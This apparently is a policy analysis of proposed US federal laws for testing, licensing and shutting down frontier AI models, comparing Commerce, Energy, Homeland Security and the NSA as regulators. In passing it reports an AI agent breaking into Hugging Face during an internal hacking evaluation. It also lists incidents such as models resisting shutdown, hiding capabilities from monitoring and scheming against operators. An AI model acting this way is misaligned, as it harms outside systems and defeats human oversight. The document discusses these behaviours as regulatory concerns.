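Two years later, Reps. Sara Jacobs (D-CA), Celeste Maloy (R-UT) and Don Beyer (D-VA) took up the same idea with wider aims in the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act. They published an outline of the bill on 19 November 2026. It would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks, report incidents and be more transparent, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Beyer's office announced the discussion draft on 2 December, in a release carried by Targeted News Service.

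The draft bill would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The Commerce secretary could reportedly block the release of dangerous models. The bill would also reportedly set binding standards, place government evaluators inside the companies, and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

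The evaluators inside the companies could be the most useful part. Under S. 5616, officials would have learned about a model when its developer was ready to sell it. An evaluator working at the company could see test results months earlier, while the model was still fairly easy to change, and could notice if managers left an embarrassing result out of their report. But an evaluator who works beside the same people every day may come to see the company's problems as they do. Banking regulators have the same difficulty with examiners who work inside large banks, and rotating the staff helps.

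Jacobs describes the emergency power as "targeted" and meant for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. S. 5616 set a lower bar, since insufficient safeguards were enough to block a model. If a developer wanted to release a model that it had barely tested for its ability to help with biological weapons, nobody would yet know whether the model was dangerous, so it would be hard to call the danger immediate. The secretary would need to use the ordinary power to block a release, along with a standard that the developer had failed to meet.

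Most of the act's measures would reportedly take effect 18 months after enactment, but the secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If Congress passed the bill in early 2027, the ordinary rules would begin in the second half of 2028. Until then, the secretary could stop a model only in an emergency, possibly without the new evaluators or standards to help recognize one. The obvious solution would be for the Center to supply evidence of emergencies in the meantime.

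A long delay is reasonable for rules that companies have to build into their work, but harder to justify for a duty to notify the government before a major release, which requires little more than a letter. The sponsors could have that duty take effect within a few weeks and the rest later. They have time to consider this change, since Beyer said in November that they were still taking advice from experts and working with the committees that would handle the bill.

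### The MONITOR Act

Sen. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, said in a 3 December release carried by Targeted News Service that he was introducing the MONITOR Act. The bill's regulator would also be in the Commerce Department, but developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues call this a full licensing regime.

The act would reportedly rely on outside verifiers for much of the checking. Schiff had been moving toward this approach since the summer's incidents. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and argued that the law should require them at every company. Verifiers would let a small regulator decide on more models than its own staff could test, but the regulator would need some way to check their work because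 its approvals would depend on the quality of their reports.

Hashim and colleagues also argue that Schiff's bill would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. The administration officially rejects licensing. President Trump's order of 2 June sets up a voluntary process in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, as MeriTalk reported. Ten days later, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to shut off two Anthropic models. After that, a developer may treat a voluntary review as something it has to pass.

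If that is how things work, a licensing law could make companies' position more predictable by setting out in advance what they have to show about a model, who decides and how to appeal. Anthropic had little of this in June. The law would be less favorable for a company that officials would otherwise have left alone, since it would now need approval too.

The SAFE and MONITOR bills and Rep. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would leave stronger state laws in place, so a developer with a federal license could still have duties under California or New York law. By contrast, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft that Senate negotiators were considering in September that would override state AI laws. It would also combine a power to block models with a legal duty of care for AI companies.

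These bills will probably have to wait for the new Congress, where Democrats will have 56 senators, four short of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry, though Democrats may get help from some skeptical Republicans, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

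### Licensing the company as well as the model

Rep. Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, released a framework for a National AI Charter Act on 1 October 2026, but it is not an introduced bill. It would require companies to get permission to operate as AI companies. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), a new National AI Charter Authority would charter AI companies worth less than $1 billion, and Congress would have to approve larger ones. Companies would need reapproval every 10 years.

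The Authority would also check companies' compliance and manage federal testing. A high-risk system would have to prove safe in an isolated government facility and get federal approval before release. Executives would certify their company's safety and compliance every quarter, under penalty of perjury. Charter fees would pay for the Authority, and a bipartisan council of state attorneys general would advise it.

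The framework is modeled on national banking, but it is stricter than banking law for big companies. A federal official, the Comptroller of the Currency, charters national banks of any size. Under Jayapal's plan, OpenAI or Google would presumably need an act of Congress, which the president could veto. Senators could then bargain over a charter for reasons unrelated to safety, such as the site of a data center. Valuation is also an odd dividing line, because a start-up could cross $1 billion in a single funding round before it trained a dangerous model.

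Much of the framework concerns economic power. Companies could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, would have to stay out of search and social media, and would have union and public-interest representatives on their boards. These ideas may have merit, but they would make the safety provisions harder to pass. The framework also doesn't define "AI company", so it isn't clear whether a hospital that adapts a model for its own doctors would need a charter.

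A bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders of Vermont would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence and require companies to suspend advanced AI work until regulators had set safety requirements. It would also permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines partly as AI that exceeds the human brain in most functions, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Violators could be broken up, and their executives could face decades in prison. Sanders plans to revive the bill in January. TechRadar notes that regulators would have to decide when improvements across a broad enough range of abilities had become unacceptable, and that no accepted test exists for this.

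Sen. Maria Cantwell has yet to turn her October framework into a bill that would show whether a failed test could stop a release.

| Proposal | Position on 4 December 2026 | Body | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 | Lapsed in January 2025 | AI Safety Review Office, in Commerce | Deployment, after a review with a 90-day limit |
| SAFE AI Act | House discussion draft | New regulator in Commerce | Release of a dangerous model; emergency orders |
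| MONITOR Act | Announced in the Senate on 3 December | New regulator in Commerce | Any release of an advanced model without approval |
| National AI Charter Act | Framework | National AI Charter Authority | Release of high-risk systems; operation without a charter |
| Sanders's bill | Due to return in January | Department of Artificial Intelligence | Advanced AI work until safety rules exist; superintelligence permanently |

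### The case for binding power

A developer can ignore a warning that comes from voluntary testing. Even a careful company has a reason to ignore it, because it loses customers if it delays a release and its rivals don't. A binding rule removes that disadvantage by making every developer wait on the same terms.

Some developers accept government authority to block unsafe models. On 30 November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an outline of possible legislation that includes it, along with independent testing. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he wrote that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay shows that a company can slow down without a law, though its competitors may not.

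The argument is strongest for models with published weights, because nobody can recall the copies if publishing them proves to be a mistake. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, as Anthropic did in June, so a mistake about a hosted model can be corrected, at least until someone uses the model to cause serious harm. If Congress wants only a narrow licensing rule, it should start with models whose weights are to be published.

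This rule would also be the most likely to end up in court. In *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that the government violated the First Amendment by requiring a license to publish encryption software, though the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. A developer could make a similar argument about publishing model weights. The argument is weaker for weights than for source code, which programmers write and read to exchange ideas. Even so, a licensing law would be safer with short deadlines and quick access to a judge.

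### What if the government is late?

Delaying a model does some harm even if it turns out to be safe, because hospitals wait longer for better diagnostic tools and software companies for models that find their security holes. S. 5616's 90 days would be a long time for a product that developers replace several times a year, and the bill didn't make clear whether each new version needed its own notice.

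Congress has set different rules in other industries for what happens when the government doesn't act. Companies planning a large merger must notify antitrust officials and wait, usually for 30 days, but can then go ahead unless the officials ask for more information or sue. A drug company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, however long that takes. The American AI Security Act, which would assign reviews to the National Security Agency, follows the merger model by letting a developer deploy if the government misses its deadline. Licensing follows the drug model unless the law treats a regulator's failure to respond as approval.

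Allowing release when a review runs late protects developers from a slow or hostile office, but it makes the safeguard depend on staffing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this criticism of a proposed framework that would require testing by the Center but let a developer release its model if the tests weren't finished in time. The requirement would be only as effective as the Center's capacity allowed. Developers could strain that capacity, even unintentionally, by submitting several models in the same month. The most complicated models, which most need a full review, would be the most likely to be released before testing was finished.

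If a model had to wait whenever its review ran late, an administration could block it by leaving a post vacant or an application unread, and would never have to give a reason that a court could examine. Officials would also have little incentive to hurry.

A better rule would hold the model for a short fixed period, perhaps 30 days, and allow one extension if the regulator explained in writing what it still needed to test. The regulator would then have to either prohibit the model and give its reasons or end the hold. A prohibition would take effect immediately, and the developer could challenge it in court. Some dangerous models would still get through if the regulator had too few testers, so Congress would have to fund enough of them.

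The small number of developers makes this more manageable than it sounds. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories and suggests that, with so few, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors. The Center also has experience testing their models. But a test that has to justify blocking a model is harder to run than one that only informs the developer, because the developer's lawyers will challenge every step.

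### Wrong decisions

Officials will sometimes block a safe model or approve a dangerous one. Both mistakes are hard to detect, because nobody learns whether a blocked model would have caused harm, and the danger of an approved model may appear only after users have found a new way to prompt it or connected it to other software. Tests are also getting less informative in some respects. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told AP that it's getting harder to understand why models do what they do.

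A protected career official may be too cautious, as critics of licensing often assume regulators will be, because officials get blamed for approving a disaster but get no credit for approving a useful product. A political appointee whose president regards AI as essential to the stock market has the opposite incentive. The law can't remove either pressure, but it can require written reasons for approvals as well as prohibitions, which S. 5616 did not.

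Approval might also give developers an excuse after an accident, since they could tell a jury that the government had examined the model and found no problem. The Institute for Security and Technology sees liability for severe harms, with no blanket protection for developers, as a backstop that could help enforce other obligations. A licensing law should therefore state that approval is no defense in a lawsuit, because developers might otherwise take less care after the review than before it.

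### Would licenses protect the biggest companies?

Licenses that rich companies can afford and new rivals can't have long been used to limit competition. Suspicion that incumbents support AI licensing for this reason goes back to 2023, when OpenAI openly supported licensing for powerful frontier models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the federal government later came to worry that overregulation would discourage AI development, and attention shifted from licensing to published safety frameworks.

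Under S. 5616, a start-up that trained a model with less than 10²⁶ calculations would have had no obligations to the Office. But a 90-day review could have put a challenger at a disadvantage when it built its first model above that threshold. An established company could have kept selling its older models during the review, while the challenger might have had nothing else to sell. Congress could reduce this disadvantage by giving first-time applicants priority and free government testing.

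The incumbents' support for regulation is weak evidence against it. Amodei may expect Anthropic to do well under rules it already largely follows and also be right that the rules are necessary. The rules he would accept for his own company are more informative. His outline includes risk assessments before a developer trains a model or uses it internally, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help build its successor. These would restrain the leading laboratories most, because they have the models worth using that way.

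His outline also addresses a weakness of approval at release. S. 5616 defined deployment as giving someone outside the company access to a model, so it would not have required a review before the internal test in which OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face in July. A licensing bill that covers only products would leave such internal use unsupervised. Government evaluators inside the company, like those planned for the SAFE AI Act, would help only if someone had the power to act on their findings.

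## Why would some bills give the task to Energy, Homeland Security or the National Security Agency?

Commerce measures things and writes standards, but three bills would give work on frontier models to agencies that do security work that Commerce doesn't do. The Energy Department, which designs nuclear weapons, would test models. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which helps hospitals defend against hackers, could order companies to shut models down. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, breaks foreign codes and protects the government's secret networks, would review models under rules that Commerce writes. All three bills will lapse on 3 January unless Congress passes them first.

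### Energy: a test that developers must take but needn't pass

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), which Sens. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced on 29 September 2025, would give the energy secretary 90 days after enactment to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. The program would cover any system trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figure but adds a revenue test. A developer's duties under S. 2938 would begin when it took steps to start such a training run, so a start-up preparing one would have the same duties as Google, even if it had no customers.

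Changing this threshold would be almost as hard as amending the law. The secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it through a joint resolution, which goes to the president like a bill.

Every covered developer would have to take part in the program and give the secretary the material needed to run it. This could include the model's code, weights and training data, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. A developer couldn't sell the model or publish its weights until it had met these duties. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum, whereas the Great American AI Act draft would cap court-imposed fines at $1 million a day.

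The tests would estimate how likely each model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". Red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers would try to jailbreak it, and outside experts would make classified assessments where feasible. The developer would then get a formal report on the risks.

The list of incidents includes loss of control, help for foreign adversaries or terrorists, threats to critical infrastructure, and scheming, in which a system deceives its operators, for example by hiding what it can do. It also includes "significant erosion" of civil liberties, competition and healthy labor markets. A nuclear weapons laboratory has no special expertise in predicting unemployment, and testing a single model would reveal little about it.

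The definition of loss of control is also too broad. It covers any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, so a chatbot that writes 300 words when a user asks for 200 would qualify. Energy would have to decide which failures were serious, or most of those it counted would be trivial.

The bill sets no passing grade, so a developer that had cooperated could still release a model that did badly. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the bill gives Energy no real oversight power, but calls it a de facto regulatory scheme that is certain to become active regulation. "Certain" seems too strong, since Congress would need to pass another law before Energy could reject a model.

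The bill sets no time limit for the testing, so it is less clear what would happen if the tests ran late. A developer that had supplied everything could argue that it had taken part in the testing and was free to release the model. Energy could reply that taking part includes finishing the tests. Because the minimum fine is $1 million a day, many developers would probably wait.

Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight of advanced AI. The plan would recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, and outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing. It would also suggest whether oversight needed more money, a new office or a new agency. Separately, the program would develop options, including nationalization, for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. Energy would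 update the plan every year until the program expired, seven years after enactment.

Energy might therefore do this work only temporarily. Hawley and Blumenthal reasonably want evidence from testing before Congress chooses a permanent regulator. But if Energy took its full 90 days to set up the program, the first plan would draw on nine months of testing at most. Chemical Facility Security News points out that the bill provides no new funding, so the department would have to take people and computers from other projects.

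The two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill in mid-September 2026, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. By 30 September, Hawley was promoting a different idea, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He wanted to make companies liable for damage caused by AI agents they had designed recklessly.

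### Homeland Security: an emergency shutdown

Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), on 23 July 2026. Under the bill, DHS would act through CISA, its agency for defending computer networks and critical infrastructure. CISA is a sensible choice because it works with the hospitals and water utilities that could suffer if a model they relied on suddenly stopped.

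The cost test covers a system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at the market price of cloud computing in the United States. The secretary would determine that price, so a company that owns its chips couldn't avoid the test by claiming that its own costs were lower. But if cloud prices fell, a developer could use more computing before reaching $100 million, and some models as capable as today's would no longer be covered.

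The revenue test would cover a company that operates the system, offers the technology to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' revenue. Revenue from other products wouldn't count. A laboratory that sold nothing would be exempt, however dangerous its model, and so would a company that offered a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. CISA would have to update the definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and then every year, which would let it close some of these gaps.

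Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing answers, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down completely. CISA would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving customers to an earlier version. If a model began attacking computer networks, for example, the company might only need to switch off the model's internet access, so a hospital could keep using it to summarize patients' records.

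A company would have 15 days to report a covered incident after learning of it. That is slow for an emergency law, since DHS can't order a shutdown if it doesn't know about the problem. The FRONTIER Act would allow 72 hours, the same limit Congress told CISA in 2022 to set for reports of major cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

The secretary could issue an order only after determining that a covered incident had already occurred. Such an incident could be:

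- a model interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage
- a model hiding its capabilities, intentions or actions from monitoring
- loss of control.

Before issuing an order, the secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would then have to carry out the order, preserve the model's weights and operating records, and warn users where practicable. CISA would verify that the company had complied, and the secretary would report to Congress.

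The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary would have five days to answer. If no answer came, the request would count as refused. The order would stay in force in the meantime, but the company could go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day. For other violations, such as not having a working switch, the limit would be $2 million a day.

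The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* notes that the Trump administration would decide when to use the kill switch, which would worry anyone who expects the president to punish companies he dislikes. But an administration can already use powers that Congress wrote for other purposes, as Commerce did in June. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) explains that Commerce restricted only foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's models, but the company cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. H.R. 9917 would at least let DHS choose a response that fits the problem, and would require the secretary to explain it to Congress.

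Sen. John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require a kill switch but would let companies decide whether to use it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). That arrangement would avoid political abuse, but a company might hesitate to switch off its best-selling product.

### Would H.R. 9917 have covered the Hugging Face breach?

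Lieu and Moran cited the July breach when they announced their bill, but news of it can't have prompted the draft. Lieu's posted text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026). The breach is still a useful test of the bill, though the result is uncertain.

A covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI said in a blog post quoted by Roll Call that the attack happened during an internal evaluation of its models' hacking abilities. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* therefore concluded that the attack might not qualify for a shutdown order. HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* went further and said the bill would not cover the attack at all.

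HotHardware is probably too confident. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and OpenAI no longer controlled the environment once its agent was on another company's servers. DHS could argue that the break-in itself took place outside the test. OpenAI could answer that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define and which might not require a controlled environment.

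OpenAI and DHS would also argue about loss of control, because the bill's definition requires a model to pursue a goal its developer didn't intend. OpenAI had prompted its models to look for ways to exploit computer systems, so it could claim the agent was following instructions. DHS would reply, more persuasively, that nobody at OpenAI intended an attack on Hugging Face.

Some exclusion for testing makes sense. Without one, a developer would create a covered incident if its laboratory tests showed a model resisting being switched off, so it might avoid running those tests. The drafters could keep the exclusion but end it as soon as a model enters a system the testers have no permission to use.

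Lieu said in August that Congress needed to pass the bill this year because AI systems were already hacking companies without authorization (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). If he has to reintroduce it in January, he could make this change then.

### The NSA: a review with a deadline

Rep. Josh Gottheimer is the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee that oversees the NSA, which may help explain his choice of agency. He wants reviews before deployment to be mandatory. When President Trump set up a voluntary review process in June, Gottheimer called it a step in the right direction that "lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). He announced the American AI Security Act on 18 September and introduced it on 10 November with Rep. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican.

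The bill would have Commerce write the regulations in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials, MeriTalk reported. Developers would have to give the NSA access to each covered model before first releasing it and before releasing a substantially modified version. They would also have to provide information about the model's training, safety tests and planned deployment. NSA staff would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

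The review would last 30 days, and the government could extend it once by another 30, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. If the NSA finished on time and recommended changes, the developer would generally have to make them before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

Suppose a company submits a model on 1 March, and the NSA extends the review. Officials would have until about the end of April to make their recommendations, and they couldn't extend the review again. If they had found a worrying ability to write malicious software but hadn't finished measuring it, they would have to either allow the model's release or recommend broad restrictions on incomplete evidence. Cautious officials would probably choose restrictions, so the deadline would protect developers less than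 it seems to.

The regulations would also have to cover what happens after a developer makes the recommended changes. The NSA would need to retest the model to see whether the changes had worked, which could take another month or two. Commerce would have to decide which updates count as substantial modifications. If almost every update did, the NSA could run out of testers, and more models would be released at the deadline before the NSA had finished testing them.

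### The NSA's existing AI Security Center

The NSA already has an AI office, the AI Security Center. Gen. Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced it in September 2023, about a month before Commerce announced the AI Safety Institute. He put it inside the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with private companies. The AI Security Center publishes advice on protecting AI systems and helps defense contractors and the agencies that run national security systems use AI securely.

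In May 2024, Sens. Mark Warner and Thom Tillis proposed writing the center into law in their Secure AI Act. Congress enacted a version that December, in the intelligence authorization passed with the annual defense bill. The NSA's center therefore has a basis in statute, which the Commerce office still lacks, but the center's job is narrower. The law mainly concerns the secure use of AI and guidance on protecting AI systems from attacks, and it doesn't require developers to submit their models.

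A later bill, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act (H.R. 3919), would have the NSA do more to protect AI companies from foreign spies. It directs the agency to write an AI security playbook (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation*, 2025). Rep. Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, sponsored the bill because he thinks the Chinese Communist Party is aggressively targeting American AI (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill offered by LaHood, Moolenaar seeks to secure, protect American AI*). PYMNTS described similar plans in the Senate version. The playbook would cover protecting weights, limiting access to networks and detecting employees who might steal secrets. The NSA would report to the intelligence committees within 180 days of enactment.

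Most developers would probably welcome this help, because they and the NSA both want to keep the weights from foreign thieves. Gottheimer's review would make the relationship more difficult, because the agency that advises a company on its security could also delay its next product.

### How the departments compare

| | Commerce | Energy | Homeland Security | NSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified knowledge | Borrows specialists from other agencies | Best on nuclear weapons | Good on threats to infrastructure | Best on hacking and foreign spies |
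| Computing and laboratories | Modest | Best | Weakest | Substantial, but mostly secret |
| AI staff | Small, experienced team | Many researchers in national laboratories | Short of staff | Numbers secret |
| Developers' trust | Best, though damaged in June | Fairly good | Untested | Weakest |
| Public accountability | Best, despite conflicts of interest | Mixed | Good under H.R. 9917 | Weakest |

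Energy's advantage in classified knowledge is clearest with nuclear weapons, since its laboratories design them. Anthropic has worked with the department's nuclear security agency since 2024 to test its models for nuclear risks. The NSA has a similar advantage with cyberattacks, because its staff know what the best foreign hackers can do. Neither agency has an obvious advantage with biological weapons, which the National Institutes of Health may know more about.

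Energy's national laboratories also operate some of the world's fastest supercomputers and have secure buildings where staff can run classified experiments. Even the Great American AI Act draft, which would make Commerce the main regulator, would have Energy help run a testbed with NIST and the National Science Foundation, according to FedScoop. But testing a model takes far less computing than training one, so the supercomputers are a smaller advantage than they seem. The laboratories would be most useful if Energy took custody of a model's weights, as S. 2938 would allow, and needed somewhere safe to run them.

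None of the departments clearly has enough AI experts. The Commerce office is small, and CNA reported in October that some of its officials were moving to the White House. CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025, and Senate appropriators have since proposed more than $60 million to fill its critical positions, according to MeriTalk. Until those positions are filled, CISA seems a poor choice for a demanding new job. Private contractors run nearly all of Energy's laboratories and can pay more than the civil service, which makes recruiting easier. An outsider can't judge how many people the NSA could spare.

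Developers have shown the most trust in Commerce, where five of them volunteered their models for testing. They have good reasons to be wary of the NSA. In 2013, documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden showed that the agency had secretly tapped the links between Google's data centers abroad. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so a developer might wonder whether an official who found a powerful new hacking ability in its model would want the company to remove it or want to use it. To be credible, Gottheimer's bill would have to separate reviewers from the NSA's hackers.

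The NSA would also be the hardest for the public to hold accountable. A 1959 law lets it withhold information about its activities, and the congressional committees that oversee it do much of their work in secret. If it approved a dangerous model or blocked a harmless one, the public might never find out why. Energy's tests under S. 2938 would be partly classified too, though Congress would get the oversight plan and its yearly updates.

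Commerce's own record on accountability isn't good. LawAI, the Institute for Law and AI, criticized the June action against Anthropic as hasty, based on possibly unsuitable legal powers, and lacking due process for the company. House Democrats are also investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions on chip exports, Lau and colleagues reported. But much of this became known because journalists and Congress could look into it. In November, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing records that showed how many chips Commerce had approved for Chinese buyers, which he would be unlikely to do with the NSA's files.

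### The best case for Commerce

Commerce can make up for much of what it lacks. Specialists from Energy and the NSA already join its tests through the TRAINS Taskforce, and H.R. 9363 would expressly provide for classified evaluations by voluntary agreement. The NSA can't acquire a reputation for openness through such arrangements, and any other department would need time to gain the experience that the Center has from more than 40 evaluations.

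Commerce can also look at more kinds of failure. Reviewers looking for weapons and cyber risks could easily miss a model that gives patients the wrong dose of a drug or ignores its operator's instructions. The Center already works on standards and evaluation methods that apply to such problems, and it can publish its methods so companies and researchers can check them.

Some advocates of compulsory testing prefer Commerce for these or similar reasons. CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the administration in May to have the Center lead the development of mandatory security requirements. The group also wanted Congress to create a permanent office in Commerce to enforce them. Companies that failed a review would lose access to government contracts, which would give them a strong reason to cooperate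 even without a ban on release.

The best argument against giving Commerce the task is that it promotes the same technology it would be testing. Congress could limit this conflict of interest by keeping officials who promote exports out of decisions about individual models, and by having the Center send its findings to Congress and the secretary at the same time. Energy and the NSA also have conflicts, since both use advanced AI in their work, and outsiders would find it harder to see whether such rules were working there.

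## How would the bills divide the work within the executive branch?

Any department that Congress chose to test frontier models would share responsibility for frontier AI with several others. In June 2026 President Trump put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge of voluntary reviews, and ten days later Commerce used export controls to block access to two models. In October he created a task force under the Director of National Intelligence that now negotiates safety deadlines with AI companies. H.R. 9363 would leave all these arrangements in place.

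### The June order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June without a ceremony. He had canceled a signing event planned for 21 May because he disliked an earlier version of the order. He told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to Fortune (2026).

The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives the work on frontier models to three departments: the Treasury, Defense (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA). They must consult several White House officials and the commerce secretary, who acts through NIST's director. The order doesn't mention the Center, although it had announced testing agreements with three more developers four weeks earlier.

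According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), the three departments had until 1 August to produce a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether an unreleased model counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer can also give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and help choose those partners. The NSA's director decides which models are covered after consulting others in the Defense Department, the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and CISA, but Commerce has no part in the decision.

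Developers therefore have two voluntary ways to get a model tested. The order's test covers only hacking, while the Center also looks at chemical and biological risks.

The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a summary of the order, concludes that the government's leverage comes from incentives and partnership. This describes the order fairly, but other laws give the government more forceful tools.

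### The export controls on Anthropic's models

Commerce used one of those tools on 12 June, when its export controls led Anthropic to switch off Mythos and Fable for everyone. Seven officials had given input when the White House first responded to Mythos, according to Politico reporting summarized by Transformer. The seven, none of whom worked at NIST, were the treasury and commerce secretaries, the National Cyber Director, the under secretary who runs export controls, and three White House aides.

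Chris Fall, who led the Center at the time, held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Transformer adds that the Center was also only peripherally involved when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

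The law gave Commerce the power over exports, yet the treasury secretary and the chief of staff could press Commerce to change its decisions. A bill that names one official to decide on a model wouldn't stop others from pressing that official.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump created the Force in a social media post on 4 October, quoted at length in Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*. He told it to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI, as well as the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure providers, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations. Its four leaders report to Trump and Wiles. The post set no timeline and did not indicate what authority the group has, as El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’* points out.

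The Force adopted a charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to do its work. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The reported charter names three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael of the Defense Department and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, their report to Trump will cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of overregulation. They will also consider whether the law should require AI companies to report breaches, hacks and attempts to get around safeguards.

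None of the four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, even though it houses NIST, which specializes in standards. According to Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government about breaches and jailbreaks. Clayton and the National Cyber Director will run a working group on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the one-page voluntary safety pledge that six companies signed on 29 September.

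This working group's subject overlaps with the job the FRONTIER Act would create in Commerce. Officials met the six companies on 3 December and agreed that the companies would hire an external auditor by 31 December and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would require the biggest developers to use licensed auditors and would fine those that didn't, while the accord relies on the companies to keep their word.

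The Force doesn't seem to have any legal power of its own, but its members have some in their other jobs. Ferguson's commission, for instance, can take a company to court for deceiving its customers. In October the four leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate fixes. A company can't easily tell what would happen if it reported late, and that uncertainty may lead it to report on time.

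### The Center's informal line to the White House

In November, two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that the administration had recently asked the Center's officials to report informally to a White House office. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) doesn't identify the office. The White House didn't answer the news agency's specific questions about the Center.

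Some critics fear that White House staff could soften or suppress findings the industry dislikes. Others think the Center might gain prominence and perhaps money. Both could happen. An office that had little influence in June might gain some by being useful to the president's staff, and then find it hard to tell them something unwelcome. A written rule on who may see or change an assessment would reduce that danger, but an informal arrangement is unlikely to have one.

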